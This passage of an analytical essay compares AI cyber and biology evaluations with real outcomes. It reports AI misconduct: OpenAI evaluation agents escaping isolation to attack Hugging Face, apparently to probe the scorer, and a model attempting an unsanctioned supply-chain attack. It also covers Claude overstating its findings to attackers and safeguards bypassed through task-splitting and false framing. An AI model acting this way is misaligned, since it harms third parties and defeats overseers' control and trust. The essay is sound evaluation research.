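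The two documents seem to contradict each other, even though the attackers must have started with a model older than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, before it released Sonnet 4.5, and its report doesn't name the model used. But Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5 about as good as Claude Opus 4.1 or better on almost every cyber test, so if an older model could run most of such a campaign, Sonnet 4.5 probably could too.

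A better defence of the card is that it was about attacks the model carries out by itself. In the campaign, people chose the targets and approved each move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft of data. They also built software that split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and they told Claude it was doing defensive testing. In the ranges, Sonnet 4.5 had only an ordinary command line, because Anthropic thought newer models had less need of the specialised attack software it had used with earlier ones. The word "advanced" is also fairly defensible, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools.

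The attackers could also fail often and still succeed overall. If "a handful" means four intrusions out of 30 targets, their success rate was about 13%. A model with that rate on a test range would fail five attempts in a row about half the time (0.867⁵ ≈ 0.49). But if Anthropic made five attempts on each of the five unsolved ranges, the model would fail all 25 only about 3% of the time, so bad luck is a poor explanation. A more likely explanation is that real targets vary in how well they are defended. An attacker who tries 30 organisations needs only a few of them to be weak, while a model attacking a well-built range can't switch to an easier target.

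Real operations were harder than tests in one respect. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. A false claim in a test earns no points, but the attackers had no correct answers to compare against, so they had to check everything Claude reported. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic had anticipated some of this in the card, warning that larger computing budgets, better tools and repeated attempts might already bring out considerably more ability than the tests captured. It also described a threat in which a sophisticated group, such as state hackers, gains from a model that does only part of the work. The campaign fits that description closely. But the ranges the model failed tested whether it could do nearly all of the work, so those failures were weak evidence against this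 threat.

Still, Anthropic spent ten days after the detection working out the extent of the campaign, so it should have known most of the facts when it published the card. The card's chapter on cyber capabilities doesn't mention them. The testers may not have known about the investigation, or they may have decided that an operation with human approvals wasn't "mostly autonomous". Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) states that models had become useful for cyber work "in practice, not just theory", but it is less impressive as a forecast because it was published on 3 October, more than two weeks after the company discovered the campaign.

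So the warning was missed on autonomy specifically, but Anthropic says its evaluations had picked up the general trend. In the post that accompanied the November report, it says they had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected these capabilities to keep developing, but says that how fast they did so at scale stood out. The card's conclusion about catastrophes also stands, since Anthropic described espionage with a few successful intrusions.

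### Forecasts that kept falling short

AISI also got the direction right but underestimated the pace. It measures a cyber time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

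AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, and progress was still faster than predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. When forecasts keep erring in the same direction, the next correction should probably be larger than the latest data alone suggest. However, some of the measured speed depends on how much computing power the tests allow. AISI found that raising the limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. The February estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what AISI allows on its cyber ranges.

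### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built its ranges because capture-the-flag challenges no longer met its needs. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. In AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and exploiting one weakness lets it reach the next.

*The Last Ones* is a cyber range, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from scouting to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Counting steps makes a cyber range more informative than a pass-or-fail test. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, so anyone following the averages could see models getting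 close before one finished.

*Cooling Tower* simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the AI Security Institute pointed out that the model had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office IT systems. So the failure was weak evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

These first results were for an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using a stronger version since 7 April, and AISI's results for it came later, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.

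| Model | The Last Ones, full attacks | Cooling Tower, full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often, so the first column isn't enough by itself to show that the April version was better. The successes on Cooling Tower make that conclusion more convincing. Anyone who wanted to know what the partners' version could do on that range got the answer late. The testers had measured the wrong snapshot of the model, a mundane mistake that better test items wouldn't prevent.

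AISI noted that the ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. It therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. It also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. That forecast held up, since an early version of Claude Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts a few months later. Ghanem had described plans to add defensive tools to ranges in February 2025, but AISI still listed such tools as missing in July 2026.

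### Seven months ahead of trend

Anthropic warned in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted access to the model. Sceptics answered that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI tried to settle the dispute by combining about fifteen cyber tests into one index.

Since early 2025, the best models' scores on the index had followed a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than this trend predicted, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months early, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

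People had missed the difference partly because some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated. On Cybench and CyberGym, both models scored near the attainable maximum, so neither could get far ahead. The gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from those two tests, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is a set of 405 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every contract that Anthropic tested, so the benchmark can no longer measure the limit of its ability. An index built only from the older tests would have placed the two models close together and supported the sceptics.

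Anthropic gave this warning in April, and the best-known public tests would have hidden it. It is harder to judge whether later events confirmed the warning.

Epoch AI looked at the security flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own software. The number of flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The true rise may be larger, because flaws take time to enter the public record. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that the newest models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

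But spending rose too. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use its models, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. If the number of flaws found per dollar stayed the same, spending 3.6 times as much would uncover 3.6 times as many flaws, even without a better model. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw when shown the relevant code is easier than finding it in a large program, but the claim makes it harder to attribute the whole rise to the new model.

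Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than the AI tools the maintainers had already used. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl has few flaws left to find, which would make it a poor test for comparing models.

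A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, but none is available. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That can matter a great deal when human reviewers are scarce.

The counts also measure how many flaws were found, whereas most tests in the index measure the ability to exploit them. A better real-world check on the index would be how quickly attackers turn newly published flaws into working exploits. Epoch AI expects that if everyone had access to models like these, attackers would do this much faster and companies would have to install patches much sooner. Anthropic's restrictions made that prediction hard to test.

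### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR's investigation found that hundreds of them took part and that they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

OpenAI had already warned about its models' cyber abilities. It says that Astra, then still in development, was not involved, and that it had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High rather than Critical. If the agents ran on those earlier models, a successful attack on a real company is roughly what one would expect, since a High rating covers automated operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The attack is also some evidence that skill in tests carries over to real networks.

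The capability tests couldn't have shown that the agents would attack a company nobody had asked them to attack. Testers tell the model to break in and then measure how far it gets. A high score shows what a model can do when directed, but not whether it will attack unasked when that would help it reach some other goal. AISI ran into the same problem when Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install, during one of the institute's evaluations. In September, AISI published simulations built to measure this behaviour and found it more often in GPT-6 Astra than in OpenAI's earlier models. Those simulations came after the incidents they might have warned about.

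AISI's ranges measure how far one agent gets in one attempt. Hundreds of agents can explore many routes at once and share what they learn, so a single agent's success rate may badly understate what a group can do.

### Zero Energy

Test results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, were mixed. OpenAI classed the model as Critical. Irregular found that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI was then building a range meant to resemble such a target.

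Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months on it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the review found no complete route to the goal. The builders deliberately left no path for the model to discover, although they had left one in The Last Ones.

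The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model is given a computer with network access, but no passwords or hints. It has to recover the password hash for the main administrator account in the research section. The hash is a scrambled but still usable form of the password.

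AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass this test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra had also passed in every run that wasn't cut short, but GPT-5.6 Sol had never passed. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

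The forecast was wrong by at least three months, because GPT-6 Astra had been available to some customers since September. OpenAI's Critical rating was the better warning. Irregular's finding is compatible with the later result, because Irregular tested different targets and may have given the model less time. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists most of them:

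- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. On OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests.
- No person or AI system watched the network or responded to the attack, so the range couldn't show whether the models would escape notice.
- A mistake in the set-up of a router let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first breaking into the ones that faced outwards.
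- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent security repairs.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

The router mistake most affects what one can conclude. Mathur quotes AISI's description of the starting point as "a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, which should show how often models can get in unaided.

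The badly configured router explains much less of the difference between the models. Sol failed every time, even though it probably had the same head start. It is also hard to attribute to the router what both Astra models did: they formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Larger budgets, better tools or a human partner could have improved the results. The findings are a floor for what the models could do on this test network, but not necessarily for how they would do against a real company, where a security team might stop them. The test didn't measure how often that would happen.

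Irregular had already measured a sharp increase in ability from Sol to Astra on FrontierCyber, but its smaller exercises showed much less of a difference. On those that simulated network attacks, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%. If a full attack consisted of 20 such exercises in a row, Sol would complete it about 29% of the time (0.94²⁰), yet Sol never completed Zero Energy. The small exercises were a poor guide to Zero Energy because it evidently required something they didn't, probably the research needed to find an attack route that nobody had planted.

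The range, which took specialists five months to build, was also saturated the first time AISI used it. Twelve successes in 12 attempts don't prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still manage 12 in a row about once in 20. The range separated two generations of models once, but success rates on it leave almost no room to show that a later model is better.

Sol's record on Zero Energy is also a reason to be cautious about low scores. If a model of its generation was behind the Hugging Face breach, as Astra's absence suggests, then a model can fail every attempt on a hardened range and still help break into a real company. Many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy, so failing on it would rule out very little.

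Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Shortly before AISI published, AI-assisted attacks hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The Straits Times' report doesn't identify the models involved, so these attacks can't yet confirm or refute any particular test result.

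Haigh also expects models that anyone can download to reach skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by four to six months on AISI's measurements. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that lag would end between January and March 2027. AISI had been more cautious in July, when it wrote that its measured lag couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

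## Biology tests, expert baselines and what people achieve in a laboratory

Researchers can compare cyber tests with attacks that have already happened, but they have no such record for biological weapons. The closest substitute is a trial in which people attempt harmless laboratory work, some with a model's help and some without. The only large trial of this kind found much smaller effects than the models' scores on virology tests might suggest.

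### What the tests measure

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) around laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that the test's developers wrote the questions so that nobody could find the answers online. Many questions include images and depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

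Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even on questions from their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not colleagues or AI.

The all-or-nothing marking understates the experts' ability. Suppose every question has five statements and each judgement is independent. Guessing would score about 3%. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would score 22% (0.74⁵), the expert average, and someone who judges 90% correctly would score 59% (0.90⁵), Claude Opus 5's score. So a score 2.7 times the expert average may reflect a lead of 16 percentage points on individual statements. The two averages also cover different questions, because each expert answered only those in their own field while the model answered them all.

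Some developers use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the 107 questions that need no images and leaves out the other 172, so its score can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

The long-form virology tasks cover more of the process because they require a whole plan rather than separate answers. But they still take place entirely on a computer, so a good plan earns full marks whether or not anyone could carry it out.

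In Dyno's RNA task, the model designs new sequences and predicts the scores of others from a set of measured examples. In Dyno's other task, it estimates whether each of 1,000 modified shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble properly. No human baseline exists for this second task, so Anthropic compares the model's result with that of a specialised protein model.

### Scores since April 2026

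Anthropic updated its version of VCT in the autumn to support newer models' reasoning settings and reran some older models on it. The Mythos Preview figure below comes from *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card.

| Model | Long-form tasks | VCT, older version | VCT, updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 0.57 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.47 | – |
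| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.802 and 0.872 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 and 0.87 | – | 0.58 |

The update reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on VCT. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful, which is reasonable because a score near 0.59 on 279 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points. Any ranking of the two models by VCT score in July would therefore have reflected noise.

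The best scores have hardly moved since April. The models may have stopped improving at virology, or they may be close to the highest attainable score, which would be below 100% if some questions are faulty or ambiguous. Without an estimate of that maximum, the scores can't show which explanation is right. The two long-form scores are also nearly the same for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic intends to drop the test in which a model designs DNA fragments that evade screening. The test's automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the grader's criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Because the grader may err in both directions, a low or high score is weak evidence of whether the model has the skill.

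### Epoch AI's critique and the precautionary reply

In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked at how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The most common public tests were VCT, parts of a biology research benchmark called LAB-Bench, and WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg considered VCT far more informative than the other two. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, the model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

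Models had already saturated nearly all the public tests except VCT. Ho and Berg thought high scores on these tests were very ambiguous, because question sets leave out so much of the real work.

The companies' private tests were also hard to interpret, in their case because the companies disclosed so little about them. In one of Anthropic's trials, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that score, or 125%. That may make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores.

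Sceptics of the risk from AI-assisted bioweapons also point out that an attacker needs hands-on skill, which people mostly learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. None of these tests measured either obstacle well. Ho and Berg accept both points but don't consider them decisive, because virologists don't generally treat hands-on skill as a far bigger obstacle than the others, and plenty of people already have access to laboratories.

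Anthropic applied a level of safeguards it calls ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg found this largely justified, though they didn't think the tests were strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a weapon.

A precaution of this kind is hard to reverse, though. Later models will usually score at least as high on the same tests, so the company can't use those tests to justify relaxing it. Judging whether the safeguards are strong enough also requires evidence about what people can do, which the tests don't provide. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for controlled studies in realistic conditions, tied to precise threat models.

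### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest such study is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried to complete several stages of making a harmless virus, of the kind used in gene therapy, from its genetic sequence. Righetti, one of the researchers, had proposed a similar trial in 2024.

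The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but not technique, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

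The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Growing cells | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |
| Growing cells, among regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure. They may have helped with growing cells, where the difference between people with and without models was just short of statistical significance among all participants and significant among those who attended regularly. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

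Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks in the trial. It suggests that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and it gives a probability of about 86% that models helped at all. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, the completion rate was higher in the group with models than in the group without.

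### How much the null result rules out

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. At 27%, about 21 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. The experts clearly misjudged the result, which is a reason for caution when companies rely on experts' impressions of how much a model would help a beginner.

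The low success rates also made the trial much less sensitive. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

A trial like this would miss a true doubling 64% of the time and a true tripling 27% of the time. If models had no effect, it would find none at least 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a null result therefore reduces the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by about a third (0.64/0.95), and the odds of a tripling by almost three-quarters (0.27/0.95). The actual counts are slightly stronger evidence than this, because the group with models did worse than the group without them. The trial makes a very large effect from those models unlikely,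 but it gives someone who expected a moderate effect little reason to change their mind.

Several features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or buy materials, they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA assembly. But participants also worked under limits that made success harder and that a determined group wouldn't accept: they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home, and got only four hours of training in how to use AI.

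An average can also hide the results that matter most for security. Five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks using only the internet. This trial couldn't have detected a small rise in the success rate, but such a rise could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

### Why good test scores didn't help beginners more

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on biology tests, including VCT. The best model reported in the original VCT paper outperformed 94% of the expert virologists. So a model can beat most experts on VCT and still have at most a modest effect on what beginners do in a laboratory. This weakens the case for 0.221 as a warning level, because models passed it before anyone could show that they helped beginners much.

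One explanation is that experts wrote the test questions. Describing a failed experiment in the right technical terms is part of solving the problem, and a beginner may not know which details matter. Beginners are also worse at noticing a wrong answer. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

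Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong.

The trial gives no clear sign that participants failed to get the models' best help, though they may have. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

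### Larger effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, tested novices on work done entirely on computers. The problems came from eight test sets, including VCT and a long-form virology exercise. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than experts without them.

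Both studies used models from roughly mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models aren't the reason this effect was so much larger than the one in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the two results and suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

That is probably right, but the 4.16 figure is also less independent of the benchmarks than it looks. Suppose a novice working alone gets 10% on a test and the model gets 40%. A novice who copies the model's answers would be four times as accurate without having learned anything, and the study would then mostly measure the model's benchmark score again. Models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so some participants must have lost points by ignoring good answers or asking poor questions.

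The study was also small. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without access to models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer tasks, usually one each. Some participants had tested AI models before, which most beginners would not have done. The comparison with experts may be uneven too, since experts had at most 30 minutes per question while novices had ample time.

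Regardless of these limits, it is worrying that about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

Developers' own trials have mostly tested written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the drafts.

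In Anthropic's April 2026 virology trial for Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent, according to *Section 2*. Participants who used the model still made 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. If any one critical failure would ruin the attempt, a plan with four is no more usable than a plan with six, so the score can rise a long way before a plan becomes dangerous. But if progress continues, the last few failures could disappear suddenly, and a steady rise in the average score would give little warning of when that would happen.

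### Applying an old trial to new models

Laboratory trials take so long that developers have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* says a sufficiently large trial costs millions of dollars, while a new benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands and testers can then run it on every model. SecureBio makes such benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them. But it says trials are better evidence, and it considers only Hong and colleagues' trial large enough so far. The group that ran that trial is planning more.

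SecureBio proposes using trials to find out which benchmarks to trust. Researchers would use a trial's records to identify where a model's advice failed, then check whether a benchmark detects the same failure. In Hong and colleagues' trial, wrong DNA sequences are an obvious failure to check for. If a newer model reliably gives correct sequences on a matching test, it has probably removed one obstacle that held participants back. Testers could then estimate how much further a beginner would get, although they would be assuming that the next obstacle wouldn't stop the beginner anyway.

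One reader of SecureBio's essay noted that a trial showing that a model clearly helps people remains useful for years, because a more capable successor presumably will help too. A negative result like Hong and colleagues', however, becomes outdated as models improve.

SecureBio also defends benchmarks as a way to rule out danger, but warns that a developer might suppress a score while the underlying ability keeps growing.

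### Opus 5, Mythos 5 and the unfinished proteins

Beginners are relevant to CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. To assess this, Anthropic had to choose between its automated tests and a few longer runs.

The automated tests gave little reason to rank Opus 5 below Mythos 5. In the RNA task, Opus 5 had the higher median over eight attempts per model on both prediction and design, and in one attempt it predicted the best sequences more accurately than any of the 57 human participants had. In the virus-shell task, it matched or beat Mythos 5 under every condition. Both models noticed that some of the training data might be misleading, but Opus 5 corrected for this more consistently.

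Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 when the models had earlier work to build on. Anthropic gave both models eight graded reports from previous attempts at the RNA task and up to 24 hours to improve on them. Opus 5 did slightly worse on every measure but one.

In the protein-design project, Mythos 5 produced all 30 requested designs, ranked and checked, while Opus 5 failed twice. Anthropic says Opus 5 got stuck in loops of checking its own work. In one run it produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour elsewhere, when the model spent hours debugging a checking procedure before it had any results to check.

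The counts from three runs are weak but useful evidence that the two models differ. If both models had the same one-in-three chance of finishing, the observed pattern of one success for Mythos 5 and two failures for Opus 5 would occur about 15% of the time (1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). If Mythos 5 finished 90% of such projects and Opus 5 only 10%, it would occur about 73% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 5, enough to turn even odds into odds of 5 to 1. Both Opus 5 runs also went wrong in the same recognisable way, which adds some evidence beyond the counts.

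The comparison was also biased, because Anthropic reported the best score from any snapshot on the automated tests but used only an early snapshot of Opus 5 for the protein project. That snapshot may have been worse than the released version, so a cautious tester would have repeated the runs on the final model.

The project didn't closely match the threat either. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that uses a model, and such a team would notice within eight hours that the model had gone silent and could tell it to stop checking and start designing. If a competent supervisor can correct Opus 5's main weakness, its failures when working alone understate what a team could do with it. Anthropic's count of the designs each model delivered also doesn't show whether the proteins bind to their target in a laboratory.

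Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming or trials with people on Opus 5 because it judged that the model didn't go beyond Mythos 5. It based that judgment partly on these three runs, so the runs helped justify skipping the studies that might have contradicted them.

Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, so Opus 5 would have stayed below the threshold by Anthropic's reasoning even if the two models were equally capable. The ranking did affect safeguards, because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 extra restrictions on biology research that could be misused, while Opus 5 got only the protections already on Opus 4.8.

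Anthropic had a commercial interest in this judgement, since tighter restrictions would have made Opus 5 less useful to paying biologists, but the judgement could still be right. Anthropic published the test results that counted against the judgement, and Mowshowitz also thinks Opus 5 falls short on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Opus 5 probably was the weaker model for long, open-ended research. But the evidence was too thin to justify lighter safeguards by itself, and repeating the project ten times on each final model would have cost little compared with a laboratory trial.

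### Testing Mythos 5.1 with people

Anthropic included people in its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. It calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging models of this class.

Experts in biology and chemistry used the model to develop harmful scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, so the ratings depend heavily on who gives them. The experts used a version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects this version had worse scientific judgement than the finished model, so the ratings may be somewhat too low.

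In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the exercise's organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

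This is the kind of substitution that CB-2 describes, but five teams are too few to establish it. If expertise made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even the clearest possible ranking would have been weak evidence. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the results can't confirm this.

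Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, mainly because it rarely produced original ideas, its plans were too optimistic, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others built on them. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation of why beginners gained so little.

Whether those weaknesses should be disqualifying depends on the threshold, which Anthropic had reworded earlier in the year. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that the new wording is strictly harder to meet, because the only barrier it counts is the lack of a world-leading specialist. He thinks many smaller barriers together protect against novel weapons, and that a team might not need such a specialist at all. If he is right, a model with few original ideas could still be dangerous by helping a team past several of those smaller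 barriers.

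## Lowering hazardous-knowledge scores without removing the knowledge

SecureBio's warning that a developer might suppress a score is plausible, because researchers have been training models to score low on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, since 2024. This training, called unlearning, is meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. The aim is sensible because a model that merely refuses dangerous questions still has the answers, and people keep finding ways around refusals. But researchers usually treat a lower score as evidence that the knowledge is gone, and a score can drop for other reasons.

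### A test with two jobs

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, both as a measure of hazard and as a target for unlearning methods. An early draft had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

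Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest,

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

A score of 64% then means that the model knows about 52% of the answers, and a score of 31% means that it knows about 8%.

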